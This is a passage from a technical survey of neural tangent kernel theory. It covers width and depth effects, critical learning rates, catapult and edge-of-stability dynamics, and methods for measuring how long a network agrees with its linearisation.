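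This proof does not apply to ReLU networks because of their kinks. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, isolate the effect of the kinks by training only the biases of a network with one hidden layer. For two inputs, the kernel is then proportional to the fraction of units active at both, and it changes only when a unit switches on or off. Over a fixed training time, each bias moves by at most order 1/√n. Only units that start within that distance of their threshold can switch, and they make up a fraction of order 1/√n, so the kernel also drifts by at most order 1/√n.

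They trained such networks for 3,000 steps on 30 examples. As the width n increased from 256 to 16,384, the number of switched units per input rose from 32 to 231, but the fraction fell from 12.5% to 1.4%. The kernel's relative drift fell from 6.5% to 0.28%, roughly as n^(−0.75). It fell faster than the bound because switches in opposite directions can cancel, and because a unit that switches at one input doesn't affect the kernel if it is inactive at the other. They also compared each network's test predictions with those of a model in which every unit's state was frozen. The difference, relative to how much training changed the frozen model's predictions, was 17% for the narrowest network and 1.5% for the widest.

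### Depth

All of these results hold the depth fixed while the width n grows. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) lets the depth d grow too, in fully connected ReLU networks. It proves that, for a single input, the mean of the squared initial kernel is of order e^(5d/n) times the square of its mean. If depth grows in proportion to width, the initial kernel therefore remains random even in the limit.

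*Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) shows where the 5 comes from. Each ReLU layer of width n multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor whose mean square is 1 + 5/n times its squared mean. Over d layers, this ratio compounds to (1 + 5/n)^d, or about e^(5d/n). At width 100, it is 1.6 after ten layers and about 130 after a hundred.

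Depth also makes the kernel move more. For one training step on a single example, Hanin and Nica find an average relative change in the kernel of order

(d² / (n · n₀)) · e^(5d/n),

where n₀ is the number of inputs. While d/n is small, doubling the depth roughly quadruples the change. Part of this is simply faster learning, since the kernel itself grows in proportion to d and each step moves the output further. For a given movement of the output, the kernel's relative change grows like d/n. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* arrives at the same depth-to-width ratio for the leading finite-width corrections to a trained network's predictions.

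Hanin and Nica's theorem covers one step on one example, and they leave open whether it extends to larger batches. They also note that training becomes numerically unstable unless d/n is fairly small, and that typical convolutional networks are much wider than they are deep.

The variances of the starting weights and biases also matter, because they determine which of three phases a deep network is in. Signals from different inputs become more similar as they pass through the layers in the ordered phase, while signals from similar inputs drift apart in the chaotic phase, and the edge of chaos is the boundary between the two. Seleznova's 2024 thesis, *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, which includes the work with Kutyniok, concludes that a deep network's kernel can stay constant during training only in the ordered phase. At the edge of chaos and in the chaotic phase, the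 kernel's variability grows exponentially with depth. This need not contradict the fall in κ as the starting weights grow, because that fall requires a bounded initial output in a given network, whereas Seleznova lets depth and width go to infinity together.

A kernel that stays constant during training can still be a poor one. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide ReLU networks, with the kernel scaled so that each input has similarity 1 with itself, the kernel between any two distinct inputs of unit length approaches ¼ as the depth grows. Such a network agrees with its linearisation indefinitely, but if it is very deep, its kernel hardly distinguishes one new input from another.

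### A network with separate time scales

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculate when a wide network stops behaving like its linearisation. The noisy labels depend on a single direction in a high-dimensional input, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. A network of width n outputs (1/n) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x). If the output weights aᵢ start at order √n, the network has the 1/√n scaling and training starts in the lazy regime. If they start at order 1, the network has the mean-field scaling.

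From the lazy start, the hidden weights move by only about 1/√n during times up to order 1/n. Training is essentially linear in the weights during this period, and training and test error fall together until the network matches the best linear approximation to the target. By times of order 1, the hidden weights have moved by a finite amount, but at right angles to the direction that matters for test error, so the training error falls while the test error stays the same. If the output weights started too small to fit the noise, they grow over times of order n until the training error reaches zero, and the test error rises.

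With time measured this way, a wider network leaves the linear stage sooner, but its output also moves faster. The hidden weights take about n times as long as the linear stage to move substantially, so the ratio of the two times grows with width. A network with mean-field initialisation has no such linear stage. Both of its layers move by a finite amount at times of order 1, and the network finds the relevant direction.

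These time scales come from a statistical physics method that replaces the network's random errors with Gaussian ones. Simulations of real networks with the mean-field initialisation matched the calculation well. The paper's two theorems also concern that initialisation, so the lazy case has weaker support.

### Can features change in the lazy regime?

St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute the usual view that a lazy network learns no features. They trained a ReLU network on text and measured how far the activations in its last hidden layer moved. At width 10,000 the total distance was 4.9, although no single unit changed by more than about 0.1 on average over the inputs. At width 30,000 the total was 10.6. They also prove that, with probability 1, training changes the inner product of two inputs' activations in this layer.

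This is compatible with a constant kernel. An inner product over n active units is of order n, and the kernel divides it by n, so the effect of a fixed-size change on the kernel shrinks to zero as the width grows. The paper's proposition also applies to a network whose last hidden layer has finite width, with only the other layers taken to infinity. In the paper's experiment, the largest change in a single unit rose with width, from 0.096 to 0.138, although the theory predicts a fall, which suggests that two widths are too few to establish a limit. The result is a reason not to equate a constant kernel with unchanging activations, but it does not shorten the period of agreement.

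### The factors and their support

| Change | Effect on the agreement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Larger output scale α, initial output cancelled | Longer | Theorem (Chizat and colleagues) |
| Larger starting weights, initial output bounded | Longer | Calculation of κ; simulation of a two-layer network (Chizat and colleagues) |
| Larger labels or initial error | Shorter | Theorem, as a worst-case bound (Chizat and colleagues) |
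| More width, NTK parameterisation or standard with adjusted learning rates | Longer | Theorems (Lee and colleagues; Huang and Yau for smooth units); measured kernel drift near 1/n in ReLU networks (Lee and colleagues) |
| More width, mean-field or maximal-update parameterisation | Does not lead to the lazy regime | Theorems for one hidden layer |
| More training examples at the same width | Shorter guarantee | Theorem, sufficient condition only (Huang and Yau) |
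| More depth at the same width | Shorter | Theorem for one step on one example (Hanin and Nica) |
| Starting variances outside the ordered phase, in deep networks | Shorter | Theory and numerical experiments (Seleznova) |

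## Checking the learning rate

Most of the theorems above assume gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps. If the steps are too large, the linearised network's error grows with every step, and the real network can keep learning only if its kernel changes. The two networks then diverge within a few updates, and extra width delays this only slightly.

### The critical learning rate

With a frozen kernel and square loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the training error by I − ηΘ₀, as noted earlier. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, that is a factor of 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires ηλ < 2. The largest eigenvalue of Θ₀, written Λ₀ here, breaks this condition first, so the linearised network is stable only if

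η < 2/Λ₀.

This limit is the critical learning rate. In the earlier example, the kernel of the two training images has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, so the critical rate is 0.2. The table shows how much of the initial error remains at learning rates just below and just above 0.2, when that error is equal on both images.

| Steps | η = 0.19 | η = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 259% |
| 20 | 12% | 673% |
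| 50 | 0.5% | 11,739% |

The difference in learning rate has little effect on errors that are equal and opposite. After 50 steps, 38% of them remain at the lower rate and 35% at the higher one.

This limit applies to the summed loss used so far. Averaging the loss over m examples multiplies the limit by m, and dropping the factor of ½ halves it. In the standard parameterisation, the limit falls as the network gets wider, so a learning rate that is stable in a narrow network may be unstable in a wide one.

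Lee and colleagues' theorem for wide networks requires a slightly lower rate, 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the infinite-width NTK. If those eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1, the rate is 0.198.

### The catapult

Above the critical rate the linearised network diverges, but the real one often recovers. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain how, using a two-layer linear network of width n, f = u·v/√n, trained on one example with input 1 and label 0. Its tangent kernel is a single number, Λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. Multiplying out one gradient step gives exact updates for the output and the kernel:

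fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηΛₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

Λₜ₊₁ = Λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηΛₜ − 4)

At infinite width the 1/n terms vanish, leaving only the linearised network. At finite width they are negligible at first, but they grow with the square of the output. For n = 1,000, f₀ = 1 and Λ₀ = 2, the critical learning rate is 1. The table shows training at η = 1.5.

| Step | Linearised output | Network's output | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
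| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −2 | −2.0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.99 |
| 3 | −8 | −7.8 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 16 | 14.1 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −32 | −19.2 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 64 | 8.6 | 0.56 |
| 7 | −128 | 2.7 | 0.22 |

For three steps the two models agree closely, and both get worse. The network's loss, ½f², rises from 0.5 to 185 at step 5. By then f²/n is no longer small, and because ηΛ is below 4, every step that changes the kernel reduces it. At step 6 the kernel drops below 2/η = 1.33, where steps of this size are stable, and the output then shrinks towards the label. The kernel settles near 0.12, a sixteenth of its initial value.

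The kernel starts to change once the output has grown to order √n, which takes roughly ½ ln n / ln|1 − ηΛ₀| steps, or five in this example. Making the network a hundred times wider adds only about three steps, because the instability makes the output grow exponentially with the number of steps, while the output needed to change the kernel grows only as the square root of the width.

When η exceeds 4/Λ₀, which is 2 in the example, the kernel's update changes sign. At η = 2.1, the kernel grows from 2 to 3.1 within six steps, which makes later steps even less stable, and training diverges.

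Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on practical networks with square loss, including a fully connected ReLU network on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. At learning rates below 2/Λ₀, the kernel's top eigenvalue stayed constant early in training. At higher rates, the eigenvalue fell below 2/η, and the loss rose temporarily but came back down in fewer than ten steps. ReLU networks could be trained at rates up to about 12/Λ₀, three times the linear model's limit of 4/Λ₀. The best test accuracy for a fixed number of steps always came from rates above 2/Λ₀, so tuning the learning rate for accuracy can easily lead to a rate at which the linearised network diverges.

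After the catapult, a new linearisation can approximate the network. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a model linearised at step 10 matched the network's final accuracy at learning rates up to about 4/Λ₀. The initial kernel no longer gave a good approximation by then, but the kernel was nearly constant after the catapult.

A deep, narrow network can leave its linearisation without a visible rise in the loss, so the loss alone is not a reliable check for this kind of failure. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives). In a convolutional network with 5 layers and 512 channels, the smallest learning rate that made the loss rise was 2.82 divided by the initial sharpness. With 10 layers and 128 channels, it was 36.75 divided by the initial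 sharpness. At learning rates between the critical rate and the rate where the loss begins to rise, sharpness fell particularly far while the loss decreased as usual.

### A safe rate may not stay safe

For square loss, the Hessian has two parts:

∇²L = JᵀJ + Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) H(xⱼ),

where J is the matrix of output gradients on the training inputs and H(x) holds the second derivatives of the output. The first part has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel matrix JJᵀ. The second is absent from the linearised network and shrinks in the real one as the errors do. Sharpness and the kernel's top eigenvalue are therefore usually close, and 2/η is the limit for both.

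In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tracked sharpness during full-batch training. It tended to rise while it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. They trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, and its sharpness climbed to 200, which equals 2/η. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training did not diverge, and the sharpness hovered just above 200 while the loss kept falling unevenly. This state is known as the edge of stability.

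Under gradient flow, which does not have this limit, the sharpness of a VGG network (a standard deep convolutional design) rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Ordinary gradient descent at η = 0.16 trained the same network in 329 steps. That rate is half the initial limit of 2/6.3 = 0.32, so it becomes unstable once the sharpness doubles. Staying stable throughout would require a rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps.

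The effect on the period of agreement depends on how far ηΛ₀ starts below 2. If ηΛ₀ = 0.2, the top eigenvalue must grow tenfold to reach the stability threshold of 2/η, and the initial kernel will have stopped describing the network long before then. If ηΛ₀ = 1.9, growth of about 5% is enough. In that case, a kernel change that would hardly matter under gradient flow can cause an instability that ends the agreement.

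Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports more sharpening with larger datasets and larger batches. With small batches, the sharpness may not settle at 2/η, and noise can cause instability at lower learning rates.

At the edge of stability, the kernel changes in direction as well as size. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) measured the kernel's alignment with the labels, which is high when images with the same label are similar under the kernel. In a four-layer network, alignment rose by 0.029 as sharpness fell over six steps, then fell by 0.021 as sharpness rose over the next fifteen. Across several architectures, larger learning rates led to higher final alignment.

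### Early curvature and warm-up

Sharpness often falls before it rises. *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2023) explains this using the two-layer linear model with a non-zero label y. For small steps, the kernel changes by about (4η/n)·f·(y − f) per step, where f is the output. It grows while f is between zero and y, and shrinks if f starts beyond y or on the opposite side of zero from y. Networks with large random initial outputs therefore tend to show an early fall in sharpness, while those with small initial outputs sharpen from the start.

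Two recent papers found the same early fall in curvature in language models. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, trained models of 70 to 410 million weights and found that curvature at first fell roughly in line with the loss. In the 70-million-weight model, this phase covered about a fifth of the total fall in the loss, and it ended at the same loss whatever the learning rate or initialisation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, examined checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-weight model. Its curvature dropped quickly early in training, then rose for the rest of it.

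High initial curvature, or sharpness, is one reason to use warm-up, the common practice of raising the learning rate gradually from near zero. According to *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024), warm-up helps mainly by letting the network tolerate a higher final rate. If sharpness is already falling by itself, a slow warm-up gives it time to fall. Otherwise the increasing rate reaches the stability limit and forces sharpness down through a series of small catapults, each of which changes the kernel.

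Warm-up also increases the number of steps for which the network and its kernel agree. If the learning rate rises linearly over 1,000 steps, the first 140 steps add up to only about ten steps at the full rate. Agreement for 140 steps during warm-up is therefore much less impressive than agreement for 140 steps at a constant rate.

### Measuring the top eigenvalue

Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue of a matrix M without building the whole matrix. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by M, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The estimate of the eigenvalue is v·(Mv). For the two-image kernel, starting from v = (1, 0), the estimate is 5.05 before the first multiplication and 9.999 after it. It converges this fast only because the top eigenvalue is a hundred times larger than the next.

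For the kernel matrix, v has one entry per example. Backpropagation gives the weighted sum of gradients Jᵀv, and a forward-mode derivative then gives J(Jᵀv), which is the kernel matrix times v. For the Hessian, v has one entry per weight, and Hv is the gradient of the number ∇L·v. *Taming Curvature* (2026) says that each multiplication takes about as much computation as two backward passes, and warns that starting from a random vector in a large network requires many multiplications. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest absolute value. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) notes that for a Hessian this is occasionally a negative eigenvalue, which a kernel matrix cannot have.

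The largest eigenvalue of the kernel determines whether the linearised network is stable, and that of the Hessian determines whether the real network is. Both are worth computing early in training, when errors are large. Each eigenvalue should be multiplied by the learning rate in use at that step and the product compared with 2. Because a catapult can be over in ten steps, measurements should start at initialisation and repeat every step or two, with wider gaps later in the first epoch. Using the same batch each time ensures that any change comes from the network. If the products stay well below 2 throughout, that rules out this cause of divergence but not the others, since Fort and colleagues found that even very small learning rates do not remove the gap between a network and its linearisation.

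For models too large for power iteration, Kalra and colleagues look for the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. They double or halve a trial rate until they have bracketed it, then bisect, which takes five or six forward passes. Two divided by this rate estimates the curvature along the current update, which can be far below the top eigenvalue if the gradient has only a small component in the sharpest direction. In their full-batch runs, this estimate stayed almost flat early on and then jumped to the limit, so it can fail to show that an instability is approaching.

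### Momentum and adaptive optimisers

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one, which changes the limit. Cohen and colleagues derive the new limit for the two common forms of momentum, Polyak and Nesterov. Adam also divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, so its limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which is the top eigenvalue after the same rescaling.

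| Optimiser | Largest stable eigenvalue | With β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | – |
| Polyak momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 3.8/η |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 1.36/η |
| Adam (preconditioned) | 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η) | 38/η |

*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) confirms the value of 38/η in full-batch experiments, where the preconditioned sharpness rose to that level and stayed there.

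Momentum also speeds up training, by a factor that approaches 1/(1 − β). In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) ran ten optimisers without preconditioning on CIFAR-10 at a wide range of rates. Once they multiplied each rate by this factor, the loss and sharpness curves almost coincided until each optimiser reached its own limit. With β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, 18 steps move the weights about as far as 100 steps of plain gradient descent at the same η, so the network follows its tangent kernel for correspondingly fewer steps.

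Adam changes the kernel as well as the limit on the learning rate. If P is the diagonal matrix of Adam's rescaling factors, the outputs move according to JP⁻¹Jᵀ instead of the tangent kernel JJᵀ. P changes during training, so JP⁻¹Jᵀ changes even in a linearised network, and the formulas for a frozen kernel no longer apply. A fair comparison therefore requires training the linearised network with Adam too. Kalra and Barkeshli found that Adam's preconditioned sharpness usually starts high, even with large batches, so the first few steps are the most important to check.

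## Measuring the agreement on a real network

One measures the period of agreement by training a network and its linearisation side by side and finding the step at which they diverge. The result depends on what one compares and how often, and it is meaningful only if the linearisation is the sole difference between the two runs.

### The procedure

1. Choose a quantity to compare, and a tolerance, before training starts. A sensible default is the gap between the two models' outputs on held-out inputs, divided by the distance the network's outputs have moved since the start, with a tolerance of perhaps 10%.
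2. Save a copy of the starting weights θ₀ and start both models from it.
3. Train both models on the same batches in the same order, with the same loss, optimiser and learning-rate schedule.
4. Compare them at step 0 and then at logarithmically spaced steps. Save the network's weights each time, in case a kernel measurement is needed later.
5. Take the first reading above the tolerance as the end of the agreement. Later readings may fall below it again.
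6. Repeat with several random seeds and several widths.

The measured period depends on the tolerance because the gap has no natural threshold. Early in training, the gap typically grows like t² and the outputs' movement like t, so their ratio grows like t. Doubling the tolerance then doubles the measured period. Vyas and colleagues read their figure of 140 batches from curves of test error and state no tolerance, which makes it hard to compare with other figures.

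Vyas and colleagues logged test error each time the number of steps grew by a factor of 1.1. About 85 such readings cover the first 12,000 steps, and nearly 40 of them come before step 140, which is about when the first of 85 evenly spaced readings would come.

Repeating the run with different seeds shows how much the result depends on one draw of the starting weights. Varying the width serves as a control. If the gap does not shrink in wider networks, either the parameterisation keeps the features moving at every width or the comparison contains a mistake.

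A few quick tests catch most coding mistakes. At step 0, the network and its linearisation should give identical outputs. After one step of plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate should cut the gap between them to about a quarter, because the linearisation leaves out terms of second order in the weight change. Lee and colleagues note that if only the output layer trains, the network and its linearisation are the same model, so any gap beyond rounding error in such a run means there is a bug.

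### Running the linearised network

Storing the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) for every input would take far too much memory, but the linearised network's output requires only its product with θ − θ₀. A Jacobian-vector product computes this directly by running the input through the network at θ₀ and computing, layer by layer, how fast each value would change if the weights moved in the direction θ − θ₀.

Each training step of the linearised network starts with a Jacobian-vector product, which gives the output. Backpropagating the loss derivative at that output through the network at θ₀, not at the current θ, gives the gradient with respect to θ, which the optimiser uses as usual. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, put the time for a Jacobian-vector product or a backward pass at that of a forward pass, up to a constant factor, so training the linearised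 network takes a small multiple of the time needed to train the original.

The earlier example f = a·w·x shows the calculation. If x = 1 and both weights move from 1 to 1.5, the Jacobian-vector product is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Adding this to the initial output of 1 gives a linearised output of 2, while the network's output is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

*Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) presents a library with a function that automatically linearises a network. Ordinary training code can use the linearised version in the network's place, and mini-batches, weight decay and data augmentation work as they do for the original.

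The closed-form solution given earlier can replace this second training run when the network trains on square loss with full-batch gradient descent and the training set is small. One eigendecomposition of Θ₀ then gives the linearised output at every step. Building Θ₀ is often the slowest step. Novak, Xiao and colleagues report that solving a system with a 45,000 by 45,000 kernel matrix took under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

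Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no such formula. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) notes that under a general loss, the linearised network's weights no longer follow a linear differential equation. Lee and colleagues solved the equations numerically for cross-entropy. For a run with small batches, training the linearised network directly is better under any loss, because the closed form describes a smooth full-batch path and the random effect of the batches would add to the measured gap.

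### Keeping or dropping the initial output

A randomly initialised network's outputs are usually not zero. The linearised network defined here includes them as the term f(x; θ₀), which Vyas and colleagues drop.

For square loss, the effect of this choice can be calculated exactly. Keeping the term adds

f₀(x) − Θ₀(x, X) Θ₀⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ₀t)) f₀(X)

to the linearised prediction at x. On the training inputs this reduces to e^(−ηΘ₀t) f₀(X), which fades as training proceeds, though slowly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. On other inputs, part of it generally remains for ever. Dropping the term therefore produces a gap at step 0 that has nothing to do with the kernel changing.

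Vyas and colleagues had good reason to drop the initial output from the kernel model. They also fit models with kernels taken from partly or fully trained networks. If such a model kept the trained network's output, it would start with that network's accuracy, and its test error would be a poor measure of the kernel. To check how dropping the initial output affected test error after training, they subtracted it from the network as well. With 64,000 training examples, the error was 4.12% without the subtraction and 4.15% with it, and the largest difference across eight dataset sizes was about 0.4 percentage points. This check does not cover the output gap during the first hundred steps.

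When measuring an output gap, the initial term f(x; θ₀) should be included in both models or subtracted from both. Subtracting it leaves the gap at zero at the start and also meets the zero-output condition in some of the theorems of Chizat and colleagues. A model refitted with a later kernel should omit the term.

### Comparing outputs and test errors

Lee and colleagues measured the gap as the root-mean-square difference between the two models' outputs on test points. Its main weakness is that it is small whenever neither model has learnt much, which is why the default above divides it by the network's movement:

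relative gap = ‖fₜ − f_lin,ₜ‖ / ‖fₜ − f₀‖.

Comparing the two models on held-out inputs usually reveals more than comparing them on training inputs. Square loss pulls both models towards the same labels on the training inputs, so the gap between them can close there however much the kernel has changed. In the example f = a·w·x with label 4, both outputs end at 4, although the network's kernel has grown from 2 to 8.

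Test error is the easiest quantity to compare and often the one that matters in practice, but equal test errors can hide different outputs. Two classifiers that each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong may disagree on as many as 200 of them. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, count these disagreements directly. They divide the share of test images on which the predicted labels differ by

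Z = p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) + pp′(K − 2)/(K − 1),

where p and p′ are the two error rates and K is the number of classes. Z is the share of disagreements to expect if the two models made their errors independently. For two ten-class models with 10% error, Z is 0.189, so disagreement on 2% of the images gives a distance of about 0.11, and a distance of 1 means that the errors are uncorrelated. This measure still ignores any change in the outputs that leaves the predicted label the same.

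### Comparing kernels

The other common measures compare the kernel matrix Kₜ at step t with the initial K₀, on a fixed sample of inputs. Write ‖K‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries, ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries, and y for the vector of labels. Then

kernel distance = 1 − ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖Kₜ‖)

relative change = ‖Kₜ − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖

kernel–label alignment = yᵀKₜy / (‖Kₜ‖ · yᵀy)

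Fort and colleagues use the kernel distance, Lee and colleagues the relative change, and Jiang and colleagues the alignment. The table shows all three measures for the two-image kernel from earlier, which has eigenvalue 10 for equal errors and 0.1 for opposite errors, with labels +1 and −1.

| Change in the kernel | Effect on learning | Kernel distance | Relative change | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
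| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Whole kernel tripled | Everything three times faster | 0 | 200% | 0.01 |
| Small eigenvalue from 0.1 to 1 | Difference between the images ten times faster | 0.004 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Large eigenvalue from 10 to 5 | Average of the images half as fast | 0.00005 | 50% | 0.02 |

Kernel distance ignores the kernel's overall scale, so it is zero when the kernel triples. Because the largest eigenvalue dominates the sum, kernel distance also hardly registers the third change, which matters most for telling these images apart. Alignment picks up that change, but it also doubles in the last row only because the rest of the kernel has shrunk, even though the network learns the labels no faster than before. Reporting the kernel distance with the ratio ‖Kₜ‖/‖K₀‖ and a few eigenvalues avoids most of these problems.

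Alignment can also reverse quickly. In the four-layer network of Jiang and colleagues, it rose and fell within 21 steps, so readings at the start and end of that interval would show a net rise of only 0.008. Fort and colleagues also track kernel velocity, the kernel distance between two times divided by the time between them, using readings 0.4 epochs apart. That interval is nearly as long as the whole period of agreement that Vyas and colleagues found, so it is too coarse to locate the end of such a period.

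None of these measures involves the linearised network, so they track changes in the kernel, which cause the gap, rather than the gap itself. The kernel usually starts to change before the gap becomes noticeable. It can also change along directions in which no error remains, with no effect on the outputs.

Refitting tests whether a change in the kernel is useful. Vyas and colleagues took the kernel at step t, trained a new model with it on the whole training set, and measured its test error. If the error stays the same as t increases, the kernel has not become better for the task, though it may have changed in other ways. Each measurement requires a full training run. Fort and colleagues instead linearised the network at step t and continued training from there. Their model keeps what the network had already learnt, so its test error does not isolate the quality of the kernel.

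The axes affect how such a curve looks. Suppose the refitted model's error is 16% at step 100, 8% at step 1,000 and 4% at step 10,000. On linear axes the kernel seems to improve quickly and then almost stop, but on logarithmic axes the points lie on a straight line. Vyas and colleagues argue for logarithmic axes because test error often falls as a power of training time.

### The cost of the kernel matrix

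A network with O outputs has O gradients per input, so the kernel matrix for N inputs has N × O rows and N × O columns. For 1,000 inputs and ten classes, that is 10,000 by 10,000, or 100 million entries, which take about 800 MB in double precision. If the network has ten million weights, storing all 10,000 gradients would take 800 GB, and computing the dot product of every pair would take about 10¹⁵ multiplications. The output gap needs none of this, which is another reason to make it the default.

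Working through the network one layer at a time avoids storing all the gradients at once. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz also describe two ways to save time. One applies a backward and then a forward product to each output in turn, as in the power iteration described earlier, and suits a few inputs with many classes. The other exploits the structure of the gradients. In a fully connected layer, the gradient with respect to the weight matrix is δzᵀ, where z is the layer's input and δ is the signal that backpropagation delivers to its output. For two examples, the inner product of these gradients is

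(δ₁ · δ₂)(z₁ · z₂).

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. For large ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes, it was often the only method that could compute the full kernel, even for a single pair of images.

A task with a single output avoids the factor O altogether. Vyas and colleagues chose two-class problems for this reason.

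### Summing the outputs

For networks with many classes, Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, replace the O outputs with a single one, their sum divided by √O. The tangent kernel of this summed output has one number per pair of inputs:

Θ̂(x, x′) = (1/O) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇fᵢ(x) · ∇fⱼ(x′).

The approximation uses this number for every class and sets the entries between different classes to zero. This shrinks the matrix from 800 MB to 8 MB for 1,000 inputs and ten classes, and from over 1.8 terabytes to about 18 gigabytes for the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

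Summing the network's O outputs and dividing by √O works at initialisation because the output layer's weights are random. Each output's weights are an independent Gaussian vector, so the scaled sum of these vectors has the same distribution as any one of them, and the scaled sum of the outputs behaves like one ordinary output. The kernel entries between different classes are also small in a wide network.

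Mohamadi and colleagues prove three bounds on the difference between the full kernel and the approximation, for fully connected ReLU-type networks of width n at their random starting weights. With high probability, the relative errors in the kernel for a fixed pair of inputs and in its largest eigenvalue are both of order 1/√n. The predictions of kernel regression with the two kernels also differ by order 1/√n. They prove no such bound for the smallest eigenvalue. In one convolutional architecture, the full kernel's smallest eigenvalue was close to zero while the approximation's stayed above 0.001, so using the approximation would make the slowest part of training look much faster than it is.

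No theorem covers the kernel after training begins. Mohamadi and colleagues found in experiments on CIFAR-10 that the two kernels drifted apart in size and largest eigenvalue during training, yet the predictions made with them became almost identical by epoch 50. They have no explanation for this. They measured only every 50 epochs, so the results do not show how good the approximation is during the first epoch, when the agreement is likely to end.

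Cross-entropy is a further reason for caution, because its derivatives with respect to the outputs sum to zero across the classes. Adding the same amount to every output therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The summed output can stand in for the individual outputs at initialisation only because the random weights have the same distribution for every class, and training can break that symmetry. To check the approximation, one can compute the full kernel for about 100 inputs at the first and last readings. With ten classes, each matrix takes only 8 MB.

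### Mistakes that change the result

Measuring once per epoch can miss the whole period of agreement. With 64,000 examples in batches of 200, an epoch is 320 batches, so agreement that lasts 140 batches ends before the first reading after step 0. Vyas and colleagues point out that a plot with one point per epoch would not show their early phase. If the first reading after step 0 already exceeds the tolerance, the readings are too far apart and give only an upper limit on how long the agreement lasted.

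**Batch normalisation** layers rescale each unit's values using their mean and variance over the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. If regrouping the images into different batches changes the kernel or the output at the same weights, this dependence is the cause. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) therefore treats such a network as a function from batches to batches, and computes its infinite-width kernel differently for two inputs in the same batch than for two in different batches. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) fixes the normalisation at its initial values when it linearises a ResNet-18, which in effect switches it off in the linearised model but not in the network. The gap between the two models then includes the effects of both batch normalisation and linearisation. Fixing the same values in both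 models, or using a network without such layers, removes the effect of batch normalisation from the gap.

**Different optimisers.** If the network trains with momentum of 0.9 but the linearised prediction uses the closed form for plain gradient descent, the network can move up to ten times as fast, and a gap opens even if the kernel is constant. This gap persists as the width grows, and it appears even when only the output layer trains. Vyas and colleagues used the same momentum, batch size and learning rate for both models, but 32-bit precision for networks and 64-bit for kernels. Repeating one network run in 64-bit lowered its test error from 4.12% to 3.99%, so precision did not explain the network's advantage. Even with equal settings, linearised models converge much more slowly. Final test errors should therefore be compared after both models finish training, while the period of agreement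 should be measured at equal numbers of steps.

A small sample of inputs can give a misleading measure of how much the kernel changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the empirical kernel matrix depends on the chosen inputs as well as on the weights. Fort and colleagues used 500 images from CIFAR-10. Mohamadi and colleagues used the full set and, unlike Fort and colleagues, saw the kernel still changing after epoch 50. They also used the summed output, so the sample size may not be the only reason for the difference. If two separate samples of the same size give noticeably different measured changes, that size is too small. The same inputs should be used at every step, because otherwise a change of sample looks like a change in the kernel.

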